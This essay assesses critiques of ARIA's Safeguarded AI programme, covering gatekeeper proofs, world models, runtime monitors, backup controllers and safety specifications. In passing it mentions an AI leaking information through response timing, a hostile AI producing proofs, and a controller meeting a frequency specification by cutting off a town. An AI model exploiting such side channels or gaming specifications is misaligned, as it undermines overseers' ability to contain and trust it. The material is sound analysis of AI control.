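# How outsiders have judged ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

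## What did the programme set out to prove, and who has judged it?

Safeguarded AI is a research programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), an independent British public body under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. ARIA uses public money to fund high-risk science, and the Act that created it requires this appetite for risk. ARIA gives each programme to a director, who designs the work and may stop or redirect it. Its *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026) presents this freedom as good stewardship of public money. Safeguarded AI started in 2024 and ends in late 2027, with £59m in funding according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page.

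The programme's first director was David Dalrymple, a software engineer better known as davidad. Its founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), begins by criticising how developers check AI systems today. They put a finite list of questions to a model and count the unsafe answers, or they ask skilled users to provoke the worst behaviour they can. These methods can uncover dangers but can't rule them out, because the public will use the model in ways that no tester tried. Dalrymple instead wanted a statement that, for every starting condition in some infinite but well-defined family, the probability of an unsafe outcome stays below a stated figure.

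*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, May 2024) gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to a family of proposals that combine a mathematical model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier that checks an AI against both. ARIA's programme is one attempt to build such a system. Most of the published criticism is about the family as a whole, and some of those criticisms apply to ARIA's version better than others.

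### How the gatekeeper works

The programme's central device is a gatekeeper, a system that lets an AI's output take effect only if a checked proof shows that the output meets a safety specification. Dalrymple suggested balancing an electricity grid as one possible early demonstration. Suppose a grid operator wants a neural network to decide, minute by minute, how much power each plant and battery should supply. The result would be a cyber-physical system, meaning software that acts on physical processes, and a mistake could black out a city.

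The work begins with a world model, an explicit mathematical description of how the AI's surroundings respond to its actions. Grid engineers write it with the help of AI assistants. It covers, for example, how far the frequency drops when a generator trips and how quickly a battery can make up the loss. Some unknowns have probabilities that an engineer can estimate from records, such as the chance that a given line fails in the next hour. For others, perhaps demand in an unprecedented heatwave, nobody can defend a number. This is called Knightian uncertainty. The model gives these unknowns a range of possibilities without probabilities, so a proof has to hold across the whole range.

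The ranges can be wide. If they are wide enough that the model allows everything the real grid can do, engineers call the model a sound overapproximation, and any limit that holds throughout the model also holds for the grid. Every later step relies on the model being correct, which is why Dalrymple insisted that teams of people must be able to read and audit it.

Next comes the safety specification, a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable, often as an upper limit on the probability of harm. For the grid it might take this form:

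*If the grid is in a normal state at time t₀, then the probability of a blackout by time t₁ is at most p, for every possibility that the world model leaves open.*

The operator might choose an hour for the interval and one in a million for p. Dalrymple also proposed a subtler version that counts only the harm an AI adds, comparing what happens under its control with what would have happened if it had done nothing. A blackout that a storm would have caused anyway would not count against the controller. Both versions refer to events in the world. This separates the programme from much of the earlier work on verifying neural networks, which relates a network's outputs to its inputs and can leave out the physical surroundings.

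Developers then train the controller, adapting a powerful general model into a neural network suited to verification. Another AI tries to verify the controller formally, by searching for a mathematical proof that it meets the specification in every case the world model allows. The search should produce a proof certificate, which a small, trusted program can check, so nobody has to trust whoever produced it. *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis that the programme's present director, Nora Ammann, published in May 2026, gives the Lyapunov function as the standard example. Such a function assigns a number to each state of a system, and the number falls as the system runs. If one exists for the grid under its new controller, the grid must settle into a stable state. Finding the function may take an enormous search, but checking a proposed one takes far less computation.

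Finally, the checker examines the certificate. If it accepts the certificate, the operator can deploy the controller. If not, it returns an error message or a counterexample (a situation in which the controller would break the limit), and the AI tries again. After deployment, a monitor compares incoming measurements with the world model, and a more cautious backup controller takes over when the real grid starts to behave in ways the model did not allow.

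The scheme is attractive because nobody needs to trust the AI that did the searching. Even if that AI is confused or hostile, a false proof will fail the check. People must instead trust the checker, the world model and the specification. The checker can be simple enough for people to verify thoroughly, but there is no checker for the world model or the specification, which Ammann describes as the things people will most need to understand and audit.

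The word "guarantee" also covers more than one strength of evidence. The strongest kind in the 2024 thesis is a sound bound with a certificate, for example that the probability of a blackout, given the model, is below p. After consulting experts, Dalrymple widened the programme to admit estimates that approach the right answer with more computing time. An operator relying on such an estimate would know that it improves with more computation, but not necessarily how close it is to the right answer. This is stronger evidence than a test on a finite list of questions provides, but much weaker than what most people would understand by proof.

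### Three claims to refute

Dalrymple thought that so few people worked on such guarantees because most considered them impossible or not worth the trouble. To answer these sceptics, he organised the programme into three strands, each meant to refute one sceptical claim with a demonstration.

| Strand | The sceptical claim | The promised demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling: modelling languages, proof software and interfaces | Nobody can specify formally what it means for a system to be safe in the real world. | A tool with which experts who are not mathematicians can write models and specifications of, say, power grids or epidemics |
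| Machine learning: adapting frontier AI to the workflow | Even if somebody could, training an AI that provably meets the specification would not be economically competitive. | A trained controller for a complex system, in simulation, that has verified limits on risk and still beats uncertified rivals on performance and on resilience |
| Applications: trying the tools on real problems | Even if such systems existed, nobody would use them, because the economy would adopt mainstream AI instead. | An organisation that keeps a safeguarded system running in actual production |

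Each claim is made on the assumption that the one above it is false, so a sceptic who gives up one can still make the next. Some of the demonstrations are harder than others. A simulation would have been enough for the machine-learning strand, but the applications strand needed a real organisation willing to depend on the result. The tooling strand also depended on a bet that category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures relate and combine, could serve as the basis of the modelling language.

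By the end of the programme, Dalrymple wanted a convincing proof of concept in at least one narrow domain where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. He thought any one of the three demonstrations would make the programme valuable, and that all three together would show "a viable and scalable path to safe transformative AI". That is a large conclusion to draw from one narrow domain, because it depends on the workflow used for the grid also working for a drug supply chain or an aircraft, each of which would need a new world model.

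In the thesis, Dalrymple also used a simplified game-theoretic model to ask when rival players would agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. On his assumptions, cooperation becomes rational if the necessary research takes less than 15 years and safeguarded AI meanwhile yields more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI. He placed the general perception in 2024 at about 30 years and 3%, and hoped that a successful programme would shift it to 13 years and 6%. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but they show that Dalrymple was trying to change what other experts believed as well as to build software. Outsiders' opinions are therefore part of the programme's results.

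ARIA has since stopped the programme's machine-learning strand. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, a November 2025 interview, Dalrymple explained that he had come to expect frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities without ARIA's help. In the revised thesis, ARIA moved the £18m set aside for that strand into tooling and made cybersecurity the first focus of the applications strand. It also renumbered the strands. "Technical Area 2" meant machine learning in 2024 but has meant applications since 2026, so the strands' names are a safer guide than their numbers across documents from both periods. Tooling, called "scaffolding" in the original thesis, is still Technical Area 1.

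### Who the judges are

No one appears to have published a formal, independent evaluation of Safeguarded AI. ARIA introduced an annual evaluation of its programmes in 2025–26, but this is internal and meant to guide its own investment decisions. The Comptroller and Auditor General audits ARIA's accounts but does not check the programme's mathematics. Two parliamentary committees have looked at the agency as a whole. The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee questioned ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, and its then chief executive, Ilan Gur, in November 2024 (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2024). The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee heard from both men the following September (*Oral evidence*, 2025). Neither session was a technical review of Safeguarded AI.

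That leaves individuals, who argue mostly in talks, essays and online comments, and several of whom have something riding on the answer.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds is the best-known critic. He works at Anthropic, which builds the kind of frontier model a gatekeeper would contain, though he stresses that he speaks only for himself. He maintains Hypothesis, a widely used software library that searches for inputs on which a program breaks a stated rule, and he spent much of a PhD on how such testing relates to formal verification. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he said that he likes formal verification and favours a portfolio of approaches, but objects to papers that claim too much for it. He criticised guaranteed safe AI and related proposals but did not mention ARIA's programme.

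He wrote in a later comment that he had attended the workshop where *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* was developed and had received an offer to become a co-author, though he is not among the seventeen people named on the paper. The same comment called the agenda "vaporware" and mentioned a bet that he would be glad to lose to a working demonstration, so he has at least a small stake in the agenda's failure. Another commenter thought "vaporware" was unfair to an idea less than a year old in its current form, and said the proper tests were the projects that ARIA and others were funding. On that view, ARIA's results, good or bad, count as evidence about the wider idea.

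Andrew Dickson wrote the most detailed written critique, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. The essay compares what people in the field hope verification can do for AI with what it does for existing engineered systems, such as the computer that helped land a rover on Mars. He too criticises the wider idea, and the essay does not discuss ARIA's programme. He has the smallest visible stake of the four people here.

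Much of what Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds attack comes from an earlier paper that made a stronger claim. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argued that building AI to satisfy proven requirements is the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Steve Omohundro later co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, and *Provably Safe AI* (2024), a summary of his discussions with Ben Goldhaber, presents the 2023 proposal as one member of the larger family of approaches. He is therefore defending his own work when he answers the critics, and he concedes little. In reply to Hatfield-Dodds, he wrote that any approach that is to hold against powerful AI must use formal methods. ARIA's thesis does not need a claim that strong. For example, Dickson's complaint that advocates promise failure rates of zero applies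 much more directly to the 2023 paper than to a programme that calls for an upper limit on a probability.

Nora Ammann has made the fullest reply, and she has the most at stake. She is a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, along with Dalrymple, Omohundro and the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio. According to ARIA, she had helped run Safeguarded AI as its Technical Specialist since before it began, and she has now succeeded Dalrymple as director, while he stays on as an adviser. She was already part of the programme when she wrote *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She calls Dickson's essay and Hatfield-Dodds's talk the two most substantive critiques, and quotes Dickson at length before answering him. Her position is modest: she accepts that guaranteed safe AI may fail, and that it would not remove every risk from AI if it succeeded, but argues that it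 deserves serious investment given what anyone could know in advance. A critic could agree with this and still doubt that any particular guarantee will ever be achieved.

ARIA is not a neutral judge of the programme either. Kathleen Fisher, its chief executive since February 2026, earlier created a programme at DARPA, the American defence research agency, that used formal verification to protect military systems from hackers. Dalrymple and Ammann both cite that programme as evidence that the new focus on cybersecurity can work.

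## Can a model of the world be trusted enough to carry a safety proof?

A proof certificate shows that a controller stays within its limits in the world model, but a grid operator needs to know what it will do on the real grid. Andrew Dickson argued in August 2024 that, at least in the near term, nobody can use such proofs to guarantee a real system's behaviour with anything like mathematical certainty. He wrote that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world, and that nobody can measure the world's starting state completely enough for a precise model. Even with a flawless proof, he added, it is hard to show that the machine in use is the one the proof describes. Dickson was writing about guaranteed safe AI in general, so his reasons may not fully apply to the narrower problems that ARIA chose.

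### Where proofs have stopped so far

Dickson's first case is the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck, which explores every state a design can reach, to find errors that simulations might miss. The result covered the computer's logic, but not the landing itself or the chance of a short circuit or a defective transistor. Dickson adds that about half of all Mars missions have failed, and that by one analysis software and programming errors make up about 20% of the failure risk. On those figures, flawless software would lower the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

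These numbers show that software verification covers only a small part of a mission. They don't show that a landing is impossible to model, because the engineers who used PropCheck never tried to model one. On that point, Dickson argues that proofs about physical behaviour would be so valuable that somebody would already have produced some if they were practical. Steve Omohundro, answering Hatfield-Dodds in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, pointed out that every engineering discipline simplifies the world until people can solve its problems. Chip designers, for instance, follow design rules that give strong assurance about how a chip will behave. That's true, but those rules have a long record of producing working chips, and a new model of an AI's surroundings has no such record.

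Self-driving cars are a better test, because companies have invested heavily in them, lives depend on them, and their engineers already use formal methods. According to Dickson, the engineers verify properties of the car's onboard models, which are rough approximations built from noisy sensors and machine-learned perception. Nobody can say in advance how many people and vehicles will be nearby, or define formally what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly. Dalrymple and colleagues accept the difficulty about recognition and suggest defining safety for the whole car instead of correctness for the part that classifies objects. This makes the specification easier to write, but verifying the car against it still requires a model of the people nearby, including a toddler about to run into the road.

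In *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, David Manheim tried to show that such a car is still feasible. His design starts with a verified operating-system kernel, which rules out certain software faults, and adds sensors with known failure rates. For the driving, he borrows formal rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed at Mobileye in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. The rules count a driver as safe if they never cause an accident, since no driver can stop somebody else from ramming the car. Simple, verified code would block any action by the AI driver that broke the rules.

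Readers soon found gaps. On a slippery road, the car's estimate of its braking distance could be wrong, and the software could misread the road layout even if the sensors worked. One critic objected that the Mobileye proof in effect assumes that pedestrians obey the rules too. Manheim replied that the paper deals with most of these cases and that ordinary safety analysis covers slippery roads, but he added exceptions to his text, including pedestrians who jump out away from a crossing, lightning and meteors. Nobody in the exchange found a mistake in the proof itself; they argued only about its assumptions, which they could do because Manheim had written many of them down.

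One of those readers, Tom Dietterich, an emeritus professor at Oregon State University, raised a more fundamental objection than a missing exception. He wrote in a comment on Manheim's essay that engineers can measure the variation in conditions a system has met before, but not the uncertainty from things it has never met. A car can detect that something is new only if its internal representation separates the new from the familiar, and Dietterich believes nobody can guarantee that it will. His examples of new things include kangaroos and the next form of personal transport to come on the market. He concluded that "safety in an open world cannot be proved", because a proof would need perfect knowledge of one's own uncertainty. He proposed the phrase "provable safety modulo assumptions", with progress measured by how far researchers can reduce the assumptions. Manheim agreed and renamed the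 essay, but maintained that the objection did not affect his narrow claim about cars that don't cause accidents.

Dietterich's argument doesn't apply to closed worlds, and it is weaker against ARIA's programme than against a promise of outright safety. Limiting the probability of harm requires only an upper limit on how often unknown factors arise and matter, not complete knowledge of them. That upper limit is still hard to obtain, as the arithmetic below shows.

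A separate difficulty is that a precise simulation needs data on the starting state of the world, and for living things those data hardly exist. Dickson cites a map of human brain tissue that Google scientists finished in 2024. It covers one cubic millimetre, about a millionth of a brain, and takes up 1.4 petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues had conceded in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough for safety, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. They proposed to infer such facts from observations, with a cautious allowance for uncertainty. Dickson replied that gathering these data is often the hardest and most expensive part of building a model, and deserved more than a footnote.

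ARIA's programme avoids the worst of this by its choice of problems. In the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple asked for applications that scientists already understand and can measure in enough detail, and in which small initial differences don't ruin the prediction. An electricity grid plausibly meets these conditions, while a human brain doesn't. But the thesis also lists weather prediction among the areas under consideration, and weather is the textbook example of a system in which small differences grow. The revised thesis keeps weather on the list, but Ammann places it under scientific modelling, where she says the goal is not certified autonomy and verification may have to check consistency instead of correctness. That is a sensible change, though a weaker goal, because a consistent weather model can still make wrong forecasts.

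Zac Hatfield-Dodds reached a similar conclusion from his work on software testing. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he described a substantial gap at each step from the properties people care about to the specification, the implementation and the underlying reality. He thinks a world model and a verifier only move the problem, because the developer must convince everyone that the model matches the world closely enough. He would prefer developers to spend their time on threat modelling, which means listing their worries and asking directly why each thing would or wouldn't go wrong.

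Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated this. They argued that every strategy for safe AI relies on assumptions about the world that may be false, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. The dispute over Manheim's car supports them, because readers can attack an assumption once they can see it. They also argued that if nobody can build a model accurate enough to ensure that a system meets its specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it by any other method either. Even if this is right, it doesn't help guaranteed safe AI much, because developers who rely on tests and threat modelling never promised a guarantee.

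They also argued that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably would need an accurate model of the world, so accurate models must be possible. This doesn't seem to show that a gatekeeper could have the kind of model it needs. The AI's model may be unreadable to people, whereas a gatekeeper's has to be open to audit. An attacker also only needs to be right about the one plan it carries out, while the gatekeeper's model has to cover every plan an attacker might try.

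### A model can be vague and still be right

In her reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Nora Ammann agrees with Dickson that the guarantees are about a model and that no model matches the world perfectly. She argues that a proof doesn't need a perfect match, because a sound overapproximation is enough. For example, a model that claims only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can't predict the exact temperature, but its claim can be true, and if the equipment is safe below 50 degrees, a safety proof needs nothing more. Ammann wants a model to be what logicians call sound, meaning that everything it claims is true, but she is willing to do without completeness, which would mean that every truth could be deduced from it.

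She gives the same answer about initial conditions. Predicting exactly where a system will go requires knowing exactly where it starts, but a proof that it will stay on one side of a line can cover a range of starting states. Where nobody can say how likely those states are, the model represents them as Knightian uncertainty. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend the same treatment for human behaviour, since they doubt that anyone could build a model of people that is both readable and highly accurate. The model would allow a class of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier would have to check them all.

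Ammann adds that engineers can often leave out the fine detail. Her example is a Google DeepMind table-tennis robot that learned entirely in simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest thing to simulate, but a learned approximation with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. She notes that nobody has certified how large the error of those springs can be. Nobody needed to know the worst case, because a robot that misjudges the rubber only loses a point. The robot therefore shows that a simple model can be useful, which few critics dispute, but it doesn't show that anyone can build a sound one.

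Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0, where developers have no explicit model, to level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world and needs no model. A black-box simulator trained on data is at level 1. At level 3, human experts have fully audited a model of causes and probabilities, possibly one that machine learning helped to write. At level 4, someone has formally verified that the model is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics, which means it must allow a step corresponding to anything the physical system can do.

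Dalrymple's thesis relies mainly on human audit to make the models a "root of trust" for certification. An audit can find mistakes but can't show that none remain, the same weakness he found in red-teaming. Level 4 would be much stronger, but it is very far off for most systems, because engineers seldom derive a model of friction or of an optical fibre from particle physics. They use purpose-built approximations and fit them to measurements. Dalrymple and colleagues name the immense amount of computing required as a main obstacle, and expect projects to combine levels, with rigorous models of sensors and looser ones of people.

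Even a sound model can support a guarantee for only a limited time. Suppose that the energy stored in a battery must stay within 10 units of a target. It starts on target, and at each step demand may shift it by up to *W* units in either direction. The engineers put no probabilities on the shifts, so a proof must allow for every shift being as large as possible and in the same direction. If nothing corrects the drift, the stored energy can be *nW* units from its target after *n* steps, so the guarantee lasts only while *nW* is at most 10.

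| Largest shift the model allows per step (*W*) | Steps for which the guarantee lasts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 2 |

An engineer who has seen only shifts of 1 unit, but worries about an unprecedented heatwave, may choose *W* = 5. The model is then much more likely to cover what the real grid does, but the guarantee lasts two steps instead of ten. The guarantee can also be much shorter than the time the battery usually stays in range. If each shift were 1 unit up or down on the toss of a fair coin, the battery would take 121 steps on average to leave the permitted range. The proof guarantees only ten, because it must hold even if the coin is not fair.

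Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that sound overapproximations can be feasible without being vacuous. A model that allows anything to happen is sound, but no controller is safe in it. The same problem arises with a gate around a self-driving car. If the gate's model allows for every movement a pedestrian might make, the car can hardly drive anywhere, but if the model rules some movements out, the proof doesn't cover them.

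His claim is too strong as a general one. Dalrymple and colleagues cite aircraft controllers, for which engineers have written adequate models by hand because the operating environment was known or controllable. The battery example also becomes manageable once something can correct the drift. His claim is more convincing where people are part of the system. In the discussion under Ammann's reply, a commenter with some doctoral work in program synthesis asked how anybody would soundly overapproximate human psychology. Another suggested assuming that a person is safe from manipulation by any message shorter than some number of bits, letting the AI send at most one bit at a time, and limiting how often anyone may use it. This commenter admitted that nobody knows a good value for the limit, and that an AI could leak more information through how long it takes to answer. The proposal may well be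 sound if the limit is low enough, but people could then hardly use the AI.

The formal definition of guaranteed safe AI is weaker than the argument around it. It requires the model to cover all future effects relevant to the specification, but to overapproximate them conservatively only "if feasible". Developers could therefore satisfy the definition with an unsound model. They would still have a proof, but they couldn't claim that what holds in the model must hold in the world.

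### What the best proof leaves over

Dickson objects to promises of a zero failure rate, but he also thinks little of estimates. He writes that an estimate that a machine will produce a dangerous pathogen 1% of the time is much less interesting than a guarantee that it never will. Ammann calls this a false choice between complete certainty and mere estimates. Besides the sound bounds and converging estimates of the 2024 thesis, she points to yes-or-no proofs, which settle whether a statement is true, for example that two subsystems will never run at the same time.

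She is right that a proof can be about a probability, but converging estimates are weaker than her answer suggests. Dalrymple and colleagues put them at levels 6 and 7 on a 0-to-10 scale for verifiers, and state that strong guarantees need at least level 8, where the developer also knows how much of the system's behaviour the search has not yet covered. More importantly, all three kinds of guarantee are relative to the model. A yes-or-no proof makes the reasoning within the model more certain than a convergent estimate does, but it doesn't reduce the chance that the model is wrong.

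Suppose a proof limits the probability of harm to *p* as long as reality stays within the model, and the probability that reality falls outside the model is *q*. Even if every departure from the model ends in harm, the real risk is at most *p* + *q*.

Suppose a proof shows that *p*, the chance of harm if the model holds, is at most 0.0001, while *q*, the chance that the model fails, is 0.01. The total is 0.0101. A better proof that makes the limit on *p* a hundred times smaller reduces the total to 0.010001, an improvement of about 1%. Halving *q* instead would reduce it to 0.0051. Once the proof is reasonably good, nearly all the remaining risk is in the model, and further work on the proof achieves little until the model improves. The sum is only an upper limit, since many departures from a model are harmless, but nobody can claim a lower figure without evidence about what happens outside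 the model.

No proof within the model can supply *q*. Unless the model has been derived from physics, the figure has to come from experience. As a rule of thumb, if nothing goes wrong in *n* independent trials, one can be about 95% confident that the chance of failure per trial is below 3/*n*. By this rule, an operator would need three million hours, or about 340 years, without a departure to show that a grid leaves its model less than once in a million hours. Several operators could pool their records if their grids were alike. Dalrymple criticised developers for inferring safety from a finite number of tests, but a gatekeeper still relies on that kind of inference, with the tests applied to the model instead of the AI. This can still be an improvement, because engineers can test a model of a grid against years of existing data and keep using it when a new AI arrives.

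Dalrymple and colleagues give a related rule for systems that run for many steps. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification for *n* steps should meet it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one-minute steps and an ε of one in a million, that probability is about 99.9% for a day and 59% for a year. Under this rule, shorter guarantees are more believable as well as easier to prove. But the rule treats each step as a separate chance of error. If the engineers have left out something that is always present, such as a type of solar inverter that trips in certain conditions, the model is wrong from the first minute, and shortening the guarantee may help little.

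### Short proofs with a backup

Dickson allowed that guarantees might be possible for rough approximations of the world "over short periods of time". Ammann thinks that short periods may be enough, because a developer can deploy an AI for a limited time and require a new proof before each renewal. If no proof arrives, the system shuts down or goes into a safe mode. She also describes the black-box simplex architecture, which Dalrymple had included in the 2024 thesis. A capable main controller does the work, and a simple backup controller can only return the system to safety. Before each action, a verifier checks that the backup could still recover afterwards, so nobody has to prove that the main controller is safe in the long run. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over, and the previous check has already shown that it can recover.

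The battery example shows why this works. Suppose demand can shift the stored energy by up to 2 units a step, and the backup can move it back towards the target by up to 3. The backup can therefore keep the battery within its limits indefinitely from any point inside them. The main controller can take any action that would leave the battery within 8 units of the target before the disturbance arrives. Even the worst shift then leaves it within 10 units, where the backup can still take over. Checking one step ahead at every step is therefore enough to keep the battery within its limits indefinitely.

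Now suppose the disturbance can be as large as 5 units. The same backup can then lose up to 2 units a step, so it can't protect the battery indefinitely, whatever the starting point. Widening the model has removed the guarantee. Whether an overapproximation is useful depends less on how vague it is than on whether the available equipment can overcome the worst case it allows. This may be easy for a battery with power to spare, but it's much harder to name a simple, trusted backup for an AI that gives people advice, because advice can't be taken back once someone has read it.

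All of this still assumes that the disturbance never exceeds *W*, which the run-time monitor is meant to check. Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea, but he wrote in a comment on Ammann's reply that planning for it would be "entirely pointless" if one believed one had a guarantee. He offered the plans for monitoring as a sign that the advocates don't quite believe in their own guarantee.

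Taken literally, the objection fails, because the proof is conditional. It shows that *if* the grid behaves as the model allows, the probability of a blackout is at most *p*. A monitor looks for signs that this condition has stopped being true, which no proof about the model can do. If a monitor in the calculation above catches nine out of ten departures early enough for a working backup to take over, the limit on the total risk drops from 0.0101 to 0.0011. This is a far larger reduction than a hundredfold better proof achieved, so believing the proof is no reason to do without the monitor. The advocates have been consistent on this as well. Dalrymple wrote in 2024 that monitoring would be useful even for an already certified network, because the real environment might diverge from the model. In the revised thesis, Ammann describes systems in which the main controller, the monitor and the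 backup are certified as a single unit.

Hatfield-Dodds has a point about the word "guaranteed". Most people who hear that a system is guaranteed safe will not realise that the guarantee is conditional, and an advocate who says the monitor is needed has admitted that the condition may fail. One commenter who works on guaranteed safe AI, and agrees with most of Hatfield-Dodds's talk, also thinks "guaranteed" is the wrong name and regards the approach as one imperfect layer of protection among several. The commenter argues that proofs about each component confine possible errors to mismatches between the world and either the model or the specification. This is less than a guarantee, but it is valuable because engineers would know where to look for errors.

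A monitor also brings back Dietterich's problem, because it is itself a detector of unfamiliar situations and nobody has proved that it will catch nine in ten of them. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, Dietterich's team compared eight anomaly-detection algorithms on a large collection of benchmark problems. They wanted an alarm that was certain to catch a chosen share of unfamiliar objects, such as 99%, and trigger a safe action such as pulling over. Dietterich found the alarm's threshold very hard to set. This is difficult because people tune thresholds on examples, and they have no examples of what they have never met.

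By 2025 Dietterich's own proposals looked much like the monitored half of ARIA's design. *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) treated safety in an open world as a control problem, in which engineers watch for anomalies, near misses and signs that the system has left the conditions it was designed for. It added that the design is never finished. In his earlier comment, Dietterich had warned that the biggest threat is often budget cuts and staff turnover in the organisation that maintains the system. If the team that understands the world model is laid off, the proof certificate doesn't expire, but the model will gradually become less accurate as engineers add plants and lines to the grid.

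### How well have researchers tested world models?

Recent research has concentrated on models learned from data, which ARIA's scheme treats as the least trustworthy kind. *Towards Safe World Models*, an October 2026 survey, examines how errors in a learned model lead to unsafe decisions, and what evidence connects the two. If the model wrongly predicts the result of a dangerous action, the action can look acceptable to the agent using the model. Such errors can come from honest mistakes or from deliberate manipulation of the data or sensors. A gatekeeper would have the same weakness, because its verifier also judges actions by their predicted results.

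Testing is still small in scale. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, a survey published in July 2026, reports that researchers usually validate attacks and defences on one robot, one simulator or one set of sensors. Differences in dynamics between simulation and reality change which disturbances are dangerous, so the survey recommends re-evaluating security claims whenever the robot, the environment or the size of the model changes. This makes it hard to measure *q* once and reuse it, because a model that has matched one machine for a year gives only weak evidence about the next. The survey also notes that many robot-control systems keep their assumptions about physics implicit and never display the futures they predict, so an auditor has nothing to inspect.

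An audited model of a power grid should do better than a robot's learned simulator, because engineers know what each part of the model represents. But hand-written models can go out of date in the same way. The results on robots can't replace published figures on how often a real system departs from its model, over what period and with what consequences. Such figures would strengthen the case for ARIA's approach.

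ARIA's turn towards cybersecurity narrows this gap. In Dalrymple and colleagues' description of how a gatekeeper could check AI-written translations of computer code, the world model consists only of limits on the program's inputs and a statement of what an attacker can and can't do. It doesn't have to include physical surroundings such as weather or pedestrians. Dickson accepts that formal verification works well on software, and his remaining doubt is about the computer that runs it.

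### Is this the machine in the proof?

Suppose a laboratory buys a DNA synthesiser with a proof that it cannot make anything dangerous. Dickson sets aside whether anyone could write such a proof and asks how the buyer would know that the proof describes this particular machine. The circuits might differ from the design because of a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door. To check, an inspector would need the full hardware and software designs and might have to take the machine apart, and that access creates security risks. A customer using a chatbot on a distant server can't inspect anything. Dickson concludes that any guarantee about a physical system will need intensive and continuous inspection, which frontier AI companies are unlikely to allow.

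Ammann answers that cryptographic authentication can tie a proof to a particular system and show that nobody has altered it since. She mentions flexHEG, a proposal to build tamper-resistant checks into the hardware that runs AI. A digital signature can show that the software on the server is the software somebody verified, but not that the chip carries out its instructions faithfully. Ammann accepts this, and writes that to be really confident we must also be able to trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

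Dalrymple and colleagues report that hackers have exploited this weakness, breaking into formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware. They suggest a remedy from Tegmark and Omohundro, in which engineers would start with simple components such as sensors and memory devices, prove from physics that each one meets its specification and reveals any tampering, and build larger systems out of them. This would narrow the gap between model and world but not close it, because a proof about a memory chip is still a proof about a model of the chip. That model is much smaller, though, and a manufacturer can test it on millions of identical parts.

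The mathematics of a neural network also differs, less obviously, from the program that runs it. Both versions of ARIA's thesis treat a network as a continuous function from real numbers to real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which they round at every step. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds warned that conclusions that ignore this difference will be irrelevant to the actual system. Dalrymple had anticipated the problem. As a stretch goal for the tooling strand, he proposed software that would turn a verified network into a program with high assurance that it computes exactly the function in the proof.

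In the revised thesis, Ammann treats matching proofs to systems as an open problem. Somebody who didn't produce a proof, she writes, needs good reason to believe that it concerns the system in question. She expects methods from confidential computing and supply-chain security to help, but only after further work. The seriousness of the problem depends on who needs convincing. A grid operator owns the control room, can buy hardware from a supplier it trusts, and can send its own engineers to look. Two rival governments that want to check each other's AI have none of these advantages. In 2024 Dalrymple hoped that proofs would eventually let such rivals cooperate. Ammann now considers a timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely, and has directed the programme towards making society more resilient instead. For that purpose, often only the owner of a machine has to trust it.

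## Can safety be written down for the dangers that matter?

Even a proof about the right model, on the right machine, protects people only from what the safety specification rules out. Somebody has to turn the everyday idea of safety into a formal statement, and a controller may satisfy that statement while doing something nobody would call safe. Suppose a grid operator requires only that the grid's frequency stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz. Frequency falls when demand exceeds supply, so the controller could cut off a town whenever demand rises, and the proof would still be valid.

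In the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple gave an example of a specification about harm itself, instead of a stand-in such as frequency. Put partly into words, it is:

*P(for some person v: v comes to harm with the AI in control, and v does not come to harm if the AI does nothing) < 1/10,000*

The probability covers every way the unknowns in the world model might turn out, such as which lines fail and how hot the day gets. Each outcome has two histories, one with the AI in control and one in which it does nothing. An outcome counts against the AI if at least one person is harmed in the first history but not in the second.

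Dalrymple left "harmed" for users to define in the programme's modelling language. They would have to decide whether it includes a day without heating, a lost job or a slightly higher risk of illness, and when to stop counting harms, since a power cut today may contribute to a death next year. The limit also needs a time period. If it applies to each hour separately, and the hours are independent, the chance of at least one harmful hour in a year could be as high as 58%.

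Even with an agreed definition, some cases come out strangely.

| With the AI in control | If the AI does nothing | Does the case count against the AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Ann breaks an arm | Nobody comes to harm | Yes |
| A thousand people die | Nobody comes to harm | Yes, but no more than Ann's arm |
| Ann dies | Ann breaks an arm | No, if a broken arm is already "harm" |
| Ann breaks an arm | Ben and a hundred others die | Yes |

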